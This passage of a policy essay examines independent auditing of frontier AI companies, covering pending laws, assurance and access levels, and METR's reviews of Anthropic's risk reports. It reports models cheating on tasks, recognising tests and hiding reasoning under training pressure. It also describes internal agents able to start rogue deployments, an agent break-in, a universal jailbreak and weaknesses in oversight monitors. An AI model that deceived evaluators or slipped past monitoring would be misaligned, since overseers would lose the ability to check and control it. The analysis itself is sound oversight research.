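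The bank study is only moderately reassuring. It tracked careers using profiles on a networking website, and most of the banks were small and visited by examiners from time to time. An examiner who spends three years inside one giant bank may behave differently. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and their auditors. Waiting periods seem sensible, but the bank study gives them little support.

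### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference between auditing pollution and auditing AI is that pollution has an agreed measure. Two engineers can take samples from the same chimney and compare the results, but no instrument measures how safe an AI model is. Some AI evaluations allow something close to a back-check. For example, a second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's hacking tests on the same version of the model. A conclusion that the model's safeguards are adequate would be much harder to recheck, because two honest experts could disagree about it.

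State and federal bank examiners disagreed most about management, where they had to rely most on judgement. A large part of any AI safety review also depends on judgement, so a reviewer who wants to please a developer has many ways to do so without writing anything provably false. This makes independence more important in AI, and also harder to verify.

One partial solution is to test the reviewers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In AI, an outside body could give evaluators a test model with a known flaw hidden in it. A team that kept missing planted flaws would deserve less trust, although passing wouldn't prove it could find flaws nobody had thought to plant.

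Qualified reviewers of frontier AI are also scarce. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms were working at the plants in Gujarat, and more wanted to join the new scheme than it needed. By contrast, only a few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, so a random draw might have two or three candidates, some with conflicts of interest. Reviewers also have a lot to learn about each developer's systems before they can do useful work. Where auditors have a lot to learn first, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

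An auditor in Gujarat who offended one plant could look for work at hundreds of others, whereas an AI evaluator that lost access to OpenAI would lose one of a handful of companies worth examining. Even an evaluator that takes no fees can lose access, as METR's dependence on free access to models shows. Having an outside body assign reviewers would help, even without a random draw, because the developer couldn't punish a critical report by choosing someone else next time. A small market might also make reviewers guard their reputations more carefully, but Duflo and colleagues note that reputation alone hasn't kept reporting reliable in very concentrated American markets.

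The Gujarat regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. Without a comparable threat, more honest reports about AI models might not change how developers behave.

### Rules for designing a review

Some of the rules that follow from this evidence have much better support than others. In order, from the strongest support to the weakest:

1. Someone other than the company should choose the reviewer and pay a fixed fee, and a third party should recheck a random sample of the work. A randomised trial supports this package, though only in one industry and one Indian state, and adopting just one part of it might achieve little.
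2. Reviewers shouldn't depend on the company for their income. The change at S&P is good evidence about payment on its own, but the effect was small. The case against letting a reviewer's owners or staff hold shares in the company is somewhat weaker.
3. A lenient reviewer shouldn't replace a strict one, even for alternate reviews. The difference between state and federal examiners is well established, but its effect on bank failures is less certain.
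4. Some checks should come without warning. The Gujarat back-checks did, as part of the package, and the banks' preparations for federal examiners suggest why this matters.
5. Serious findings should lead to serious penalties, and reviewers need training and experience more than large numbers. Both rules rest on patterns within the Gujarat and bank studies that could have other causes.
6. Companies shouldn't certify the riskiest parts of their own products, and reviewers who work inside a company should change every few years. These rules rest on individual cases and common sense. Frequent rotation also has a cost, because a new reviewer needs time to learn where to look.

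## What laws and proposals would require of a reviewer

A court ordered the factories in Gujarat to admit auditors. AI companies face weaker requirements. The laws in force mostly require a frontier developer to publish its safety plans, follow them and report accidents. They do not specify most of what a good reviewer would need, such as enough time, inside access and consequences when the findings are bad. Researchers and campaigners have proposed much more detailed rules, and a bill in Congress would adopt some of them.

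### The laws in force

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Their providers must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't itself require outside testers, but its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, generally does. A signatory may go without them if its model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it starts looking early and finds nobody qualified. Few evaluators are available, so the second exception could apply often.

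California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, and the report must disclose how much they were involved. A company that used no outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies less time to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law.

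| Law | Who it covers | Outside review | In force from | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Independent evaluators for companies that sign the Code, with exceptions | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Under the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
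| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for those above $500 million in yearly revenue | No requirement | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No requirement | January 2027 | 72 hours |

These deadlines start only when a company knows it has had an incident. A shorter deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's engineers were slow to understand what they had seen. Under SB 53's definition of an incident, a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, although there is a separate category for models that deceive their developer to evade its controls. An AI system could break into another company's systems and do a lot of damage without the incident clearly falling into either category.

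### Following the rules, and whether the rules are any good

A reviewer can check whether a company follows its safety framework, but a company with a weak framework could pass every such review. A reviewer can also check whether the framework is good enough. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the first check compliance and the second adequacy.

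Checking whether a company follows its own safety framework is a good place to start, because a reviewer can do it without deciding how safe an AI model ought to be. In 2025 Homewood and colleagues described how outsiders could review this compliance, and proposed minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. Such a review might have caught the breaches of internal policy that California now alleges against OpenAI.

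The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would ask both questions, but of different companies. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes three tiers:

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish reports on its models and report incidents |
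| Large | Also has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years | Also publish a safety framework, register, and have an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Has $5 billion in revenue and has spent $10 billion over three years | Also hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The yearly audit would cover compliance, while a licensed verifier, which only about five companies would need, would judge whether a company's measures are adequate. Under *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an assessment covers the company's framework, governance, monitoring and response to the risks it detects. The verifier must decide whether these together achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This is the right question, but answering it is largely a matter of judgement.

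Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to examine the whole company, because a review of one part can be accurate and still mislead. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditors examine the best-known model while a riskier one is in use inside the company.
- They test a model properly, but the company then gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter.
- Each part is safe alone, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may carry it out in pieces when software links many conversations together.
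- The public product is secure, but the computers that store the model aren't. A thief who copied the model could run it without any of the company's safeguards.

An auditor would need to look at the company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this for the largest companies, since it covers governance and internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their own internal-use risk assessments to the state, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check them.

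### Four levels of assurance

Two reviewers can reach the same conclusion on very different grounds. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how strong those grounds are.

At AAL-1, a small team examines one system. It runs its own tests through the same kind of API that customers use, but can turn off the safety filters. It also reads some internal documents and interviews a few key employees. This can reveal a dangerous capability that standard tests bring out, or an obvious gap between the company's policies and its paperwork. But the team mostly trusts what the company tells it, and its findings go out of date quickly.

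At AAL-2, the auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described. They read records of release decisions and past incidents, and interview people in several departments to compare practice with policy. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers are using. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but the auditors see only samples, and they assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

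At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for several years and may examine anything. The auditors can study the inside of every model and watch major decisions as the company makes them. They also check whether the company's known projects explain how much computing power it has used, since a large excess may mean it trained a model without telling anyone. Someone other than the company has to pay for the audit.

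At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company has plenty of money and is trying to cheat. The company's computers would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and inspectors would sometimes arrive without warning. Whistleblowers could earn rewards, and several audit teams would work without sharing any dependencies. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to check whether the United States and China were keeping an AI safety agreement.

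| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Well-hidden capabilities, other systems, and deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years | Several million dollars a year | Collusion and tampering with the monitoring itself |
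| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be possible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if the methods soon received heavy investment.

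Even AAL-1 would be an improvement for a company that has only tested itself. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so an AAL-1 audit of a released model would probably have missed the weaknesses behind it. An AAL-2 audit might have found them if its sample included the relevant records. AAL-2 therefore seems closer to the minimum for a company worried mainly about its agents escaping during development.

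Cost is a weak objection to mandatory audits. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act would have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, and an audit at $5 million a year would add at most 0.15% to that. Secrecy and the shortage of auditors are bigger obstacles. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from mandatory audits, though they would also know better than most what an audit can find.

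None of the laws in the table of deadlines sets a level of assurance. If Congress required an "independent audit" and said nothing more, a company could meet that requirement with a few weeks of undemanding interviews.

### How far inside a model a reviewer can look

The EU's Code of Practice provides for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define exactly what that means. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to define it more concretely by separating access to the model from information about it, and by distinguishing three levels of model access.

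Black-box access lets an evaluator question the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and some ability to change them. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its internal signals while it runs.

The level of access affects what an evaluator can find. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for an attack once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has only about a 1% chance of seeing them, but if a million people each asked once, about 100 would get them. An evaluator with grey-box access can read the probability the model assigns to each next word, and so estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for one to appear. Grey-box access can also let the evaluator train the model a little further, which sometimes brings out capabilities that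 would otherwise stay hidden.

Evaluators also need information from the company to interpret their results. The company might disclose only that its own tests didn't contradict theirs, or it might share the full results and transcripts. If a model fails a hacking test, the company's instructions to it may show whether it lacked the skill or was told to refuse.

Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels:

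| | Access level 1 | Access level 2 | Access level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including versions without safeguards | Grey-box | White-box |
| Information | Topics in the training data, safeguards, and statements about internal tests | Also how the company ran its tests and configured the model | Also full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
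| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | The largest jumps, or launches that depend on the result |

They interpret the Code as requiring at least access level 1, and think companies could already provide level 2. They accept that others could read the Code differently.

The Code recognises three standards for what is appropriate, and the lowest, "best practice", means what model providers generally accept. If every company gave evaluators poor access, that could become best practice. Charnock and colleagues say that following best practice may not be enough to comply, but a regulator would find it easier to enforce a list of specific rights.

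Companies reasonably object that deeper access makes their secrets less safe. Someone with grey-box access may be able to work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it produces. A version of the model without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally pass ideas from one to another.

Most of this danger comes from letting evaluators take material away, which they often don't need to do. A company can keep the model on its own servers, let evaluators run tests, including some white-box tests, through a controlled connection, and record everything they open. Brundage and colleagues also describe a method that keeps the company from seeing the evaluator's tests and the evaluator from copying the model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems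 that weren't in commercial use.

These precautions make a good case for grey-box access now, but a weaker one for white-box access. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had never tried white-box access on a closed commercial model, so nobody knows how well the precautions would work there.

### Twenty working days

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. A year later, SecureBio had four days with Astra.

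In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and try some obvious tricks. It usually can't build new tests for an unfamiliar model, or find out whether the model failed a test because it is safe or because the evaluator's software has a bug. With more time, an evaluator can therefore correct false alarms as well as find dangers.

Companies often keep changing a model until shortly before its release, so the version an evaluator receives 20 days earlier may differ from the one customers get. A short second check on the final version would address much of this problem. Companies could also start outside testing earlier, when they begin to use the model internally.

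A reviewer doesn't need to work to a launch date when assessing things that change more slowly, such as a company's security or how it makes decisions. The FRONTIER Act calls for ongoing assessment of the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each favourable finding, such as the company not changing the model or its filters, and would automatically downgrade the finding when a condition no longer held.

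### Qualified reviewers, and who pays them

A good review of a frontier developer needs people who understand AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, and for some dangers it also needs biologists or weapons specialists. Few organisations have all these experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor bring in specialists and take responsibility for the whole report.

Several bills would set up a way to recognise qualified reviewers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Department of Commerce would license verifiers and set minimum technical qualifications. ARI would have the government accredit them separately for each kind of risk, so that expertise in hacking wouldn't qualify a firm to certify a company's handling of biological weapons risks. California's AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors through which people could report misconduct, but being listed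 wouldn't show that an auditor is competent.

Auditors' independence is harder to secure when there are so few clients. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. To stay below 15%, an auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size, but the FRONTIER Act's top tier has about five companies. An auditor could also earn money from smaller AI companies or other work, but one that examined only the leading developers couldn't meet the usual standard. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

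They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit. A bill in the New York State Senate, separate from the RAISE Act, would let the state stop a verifier's employees from joining a frontier developer for some time after they leave. These rules address the reviewer's personal interests, but not a company's power to replace its reviewer with a friendlier one the next year.

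ARI proposes that developers pay examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, and that verifiers be paid from that fund. It would also rotate verifiers and limit how much of their income could come from one developer. This is close to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be institutionally independent of the companies they assess and directs the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules on conflicts of interest. But each developer would "retain" its own verifier, which suggests that it would choose and pay the firm that judges it. Based on evidence from other industries, this is probably the bill's weakest feature.

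### When the findings are bad

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state in their reports what they examined, what they left out and how confident they are. The company could correct factual errors before publication, and the report would record the company's objections. The board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while outsiders would get a summary or redacted version. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor should count that against it. SB 53 only requires the company to disclose how much evaluators were involved, and gives evaluators no right to publish what they found.

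Publishing a review may not be enough if a launch is days away. The EU has the clearest legal power to stop a model. The European Commission can carry out its own evaluations, appoint independent experts to help, and require a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the company could still use a withdrawn model internally in California, and much of the danger may come from internal use.

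*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification, compares American proposals from the early summer of 2026. Under a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found a serious problem would notify federal and state attorneys general, who could ask a court for an order against the company. Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or deter a release if outside assessors found the risk unacceptable. OpenAI's plan would have given the government only an advisory role.

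The FRONTIER Act as introduced would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company with $5 billion in yearly revenue, the minimum for the top tier, takes in nearly $14 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation would be about 7% of that, so fines alone might not deter it from an important launch.

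The bill would let the Commerce Department impose emergency restrictions only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill when it appeared but asked for tools that the government could use to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was close. This request is reasonable because a reviewer who finds poor controls on internal agents may be unable to prove that disaster is imminent, and by the time anyone can, it may be too late to do much about it.

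ARI proposes emergency orders that could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force for a limited period while the court considered the evidence.

ARI's rule for ordinary disputes may be more useful. If a company and its examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the company would stop developing or deploying the model until they settled the question. Delay would cost the company money, so it would have a reason to give examiners good evidence quickly. But an examiner who was wrong or slow could hold up a safe model at great expense.

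The US government may already have an informal power to block releases. ARI says that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases using criteria it hasn't specified, and *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, describes a standing government veto as the status quo. Both groups are arguing for a more formal system, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem. If they are right, the veto could stop a dangerous model, but companies and the public can't predict when officials will use it or find out whether they used it well.

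### Private verifiers or government examiners

Supporters of private verifiers argue that the government can't easily keep up with AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that the bill would use the expertise, capacity and competitive incentives of specialist firms. The Commerce Department would decide who could act as a verifier and step in only in an emergency.

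Competition could also reward leniency, because developers have a reason to prefer verifiers that approve their models quickly. Fathom replies that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate, but that threat is useful only if someone discovers the bad work before it leads to a disaster. Fathom has championed the idea of a competitive market for two years, yet it concedes that such a market fits voluntary certification better than mandatory reviews of catastrophic risks.

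States have mostly tried voluntary review. According to Fathom, Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026, and in May Connecticut authorised a pilot in which companies can have their products checked against safety goals set by the state. California's SB 813 proposed that private bodies certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would encourage companies to take part, but it would also make a lenient certificate much more valuable. ARI proposes giving developers no legal protection for passing a review, and making verifiers liable for negligence once the system depends on them.

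ARI thinks there is no healthy market of verifiers yet, so it would start with the government and move towards private firms in three phases:

1. The government does all the examinations.
2. Each developer faces both the government and an accredited verifier of its own choice for each kind of risk.
3. The developer chooses one verifier and the government assigns another.

The government would always do some examinations itself, which would keep its staff in practice and give it results to compare with those of private examiners. If two examiners reached very different conclusions, the regulator would find out why. The government would also keep the final say on whether a company's framework was adequate.

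This depends on the government hiring enough experts, which it may not be able to do. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the bill establishes the responsible under secretary in a single line of its definitions section. That official would have to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the rules for licensing verifiers, among many other duties. ARI's plan would require considerably more of the government from the first day. ARI expects the number of examinations to be a bigger problem than their difficulty, and asks for dedicated funding and special hiring powers. Even with these, the government would compete for staff with companies that can pay far more.

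Government examiners have some advantages that are hard to buy. Third Way notes that federal agencies have classified information that may affect whether a model is safe to release. Government examiners also don't need to win the developer's business. But they may be under political pressure to be lenient, as state bank supervisors apparently were when their local economies weakened. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants mandatory government review and has said private audits alone aren't enough.

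A shortage of reviewers could turn either system into a bottleneck. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, describes a hypothetical in which there are only three qualified firms, with nine-month waiting lists, which would have the effect of a ban that nobody had voted for. The FRONTIER Act limits this danger by reserving licensed verifiers for the largest companies, and would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, study the market every year. Those companies could afford to help train more reviewers, but the money would need to go through a common fund.

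ARI's third phase fits the evidence from other industries better than a market in which every developer picks its own examiner. Under it, a company could still choose a lenient firm, but it would know that a second firm, which it hadn't chosen, was examining the same risks. The arrangement would be better still if each firm collected its own evidence. Nobody has tried ARI's plan on an AI company, and its early phases could fail for lack of staff before the later ones began.

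### A voluntary accord and an unfinished bill

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could legally ignore its auditor's findings.

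The FRONTIER Act would be binding, but Congress hasn't passed it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and no action since 23 July, when the bill was introduced and sent to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September the bill's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could join a larger package ready for a vote in December. OpenAI supports the requirement for outside audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

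The Democrats then won control of the House in the midterm elections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it by 1 December. Obernolte hadn't agreed to her changes, and she might go ahead without him. Her version would require more incident reporting, and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement.

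Trahan's office said the original bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so a state could still require more of reviewers than Congress does.

Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to take over the main committee handling the bill in January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

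## Trials of outside review inside AI companies

While Congress argued over who should inspect AI companies, some companies were already giving reviewers access under terms they negotiated with each reviewer.

The oldest arrangement is a short test before a model's release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its first results, on GPT-4 and Claude, in March 2023. By autumn 2026, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* listed 15 reports on particular models' abilities. METR produced 12 in partnership with the models' developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone could download, so METR didn't need permission to test them.

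Developers often invite several testers at once. In reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given early versions and launch candidates of its o3 model to METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and British governments' AI institutes. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), such tests are meant to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards.

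When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, it asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. METR also found many cases of the model cheating. But it did the work under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and added that no other report on its website had needed such approval.

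A short test can find a problem without leaving time to check the fix. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting a model to ignore its safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness and confirmed the fix with its own tests. The institute couldn't properly test the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. OpenAI was also not obliged to act on the institute's findings.

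### Reviewing the company's argument

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic tried a different kind of review, in which it wrote its own case that its models were safe and let METR check the reasoning and some of the evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions was very low but not fully negligible. The company published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

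METR began its review on 20 August and published it about ten weeks later. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds.

Near the start of the review, METR also gave Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had filled in. METR asked, for example, whether Anthropic had trained the model to hide an ability, whether METR could see the model's unedited reasoning, and whether the company knew of any sign that the model deliberately underperformed in tests. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. The interviews were a sensible safeguard against misleading answers, but METR had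 done only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. After reading the checklist answers, METR also asked whether any employee had raised a whistleblower complaint about the report or the work it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports that it had broken its safety policy on sabotage risks.

The most useful result concerned training pressure on the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave it out, and overseers who read the text will see less than they think. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that it might not have been. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic then revised parts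 of its report.

METR's question led Anthropic to correct an error about its own model. The correction depended on Anthropic investigating honestly, because METR hadn't found the error in Anthropic's records. A company that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had little chance of noticing. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the new model than into earlier ones.

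An earlier draft of METR's review had six significant objections and 17 minor ones. The published version had three significant and nine minor, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the others. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main remaining disagreement was that the model might misbehave almost by instinct, without needing to write down a plan, and might recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but made no changes.

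In March, METR (2026) reviewed a second report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It thought Anthropic's alignment tests might be weaker than they looked because the model could detect when it was being tested. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

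That last piece of evidence is reasonable to use, but nobody has it when deciding whether to release a model. It is also little help in assessing dangers that would arise only rarely or only inside the company.

### The May 2026 review

METR (2026) published a much more critical review on 8 May. It covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that a model might automate research and development and so speed up AI progress or other hazardous work. Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged that the report didn't adequately support it.

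Anthropic's argument had three steps:

1. Opus 4.6 couldn't fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore couldn't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is a good early proxy for other fields, so if the model couldn't automate that, the risk from automated research in any field was low for now.

Anthropic would ideally have used tests for the first step, but Opus 4.6 had become too good for most of the company's autonomy tests to be informative. Instead, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, asking them whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools and supporting software.

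The lowest estimate employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey results would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 1% or at 40%. A 40% chance of automating the work of Anthropic's junior researchers within three months would hardly show that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 participants gave a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR said the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and one hadn't answered.

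METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It objected to the method, because if a company questions only the people who give worrying answers, any errors it corrects will tend to make the model look safer. The survey's wording also encouraged reassuring answers. Its title referred to the danger level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

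METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out two further problems, which would have remained even with a perfect survey. First, METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work. Second, a model doesn't have to automate all of AI research to be dangerous. If AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

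METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence outside Anthropic's original report, including its own tests of the model and several months of public use without credible reports of automated research. It said it would likely have disagreed based on the evidence in that report alone.

METR wrote two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that took account of two changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would make clear that one person had never directly answered, and would describe the assumed improvements to the model's software as "modest", as the survey had. These changes dealt with one significant objection and one minor one, leaving four significant and three minor. Editing the report could not have fixed the survey's range of answers, so METR recommended a larger and more neutrally worded survey next time, with an option such as "<1% chance".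 It also suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were becoming more efficient.

Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review but didn't use it, and it made no redactions. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would probably have noticed if no review had appeared. METR still wanted future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a review.

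Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. But it faced no penalty for the weak evidence and no deadline for producing better evidence. METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, including the new section on automated research, and published those reviews on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's *Updates*.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, may also request an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). A review requested by the trustees would at least not depend on management wanting one.

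### Four companies at once

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports started from the arguments Anthropic had chosen to make. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR chose its own question and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The question was whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

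Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its AI was improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. After that, METR wrote a public report on all four companies. They received a draft a week before publication and could comment on it, but they had no right to approve it.

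METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. One company's report on its own model would probably not have given outsiders such a clear warning about the whole industry.

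The companies still had a lot of control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), until a company approved the use of its secrets, it could have left without METR telling anyone. The public therefore can't tell from the report whether a fifth company took part and dropped out after a bad result. Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR said that nothing else important to those conclusions was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement.

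METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it was unusually frank that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That may have made it easier to recruit all four, but it meant that customers and regulators couldn't easily use the report to put pressure on the worst of them.

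### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

METR's other reviews in 2026 were planned, but its investigation of the Hugging Face attack followed an accident. On 28 July, about two weeks after the attack, METR published a general proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, covering the questions to ask, the access they might need and how to share the results. It published its own findings on 26 August and called the investigation "brief" in the title. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation among its unpaid projects in partnership with a company.

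According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control instead of safety"), which relays a Reuters story, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information. The researchers said that the main conclusions stayed the same. This second-hand account doesn't show how large the changes were. Even so, a company that can change a report's emphasis can influence what most readers take from it without altering any finding.

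METR and other outside researchers have also stress-tested the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, and found previously unknown weaknesses at both companies.

### The September pledges

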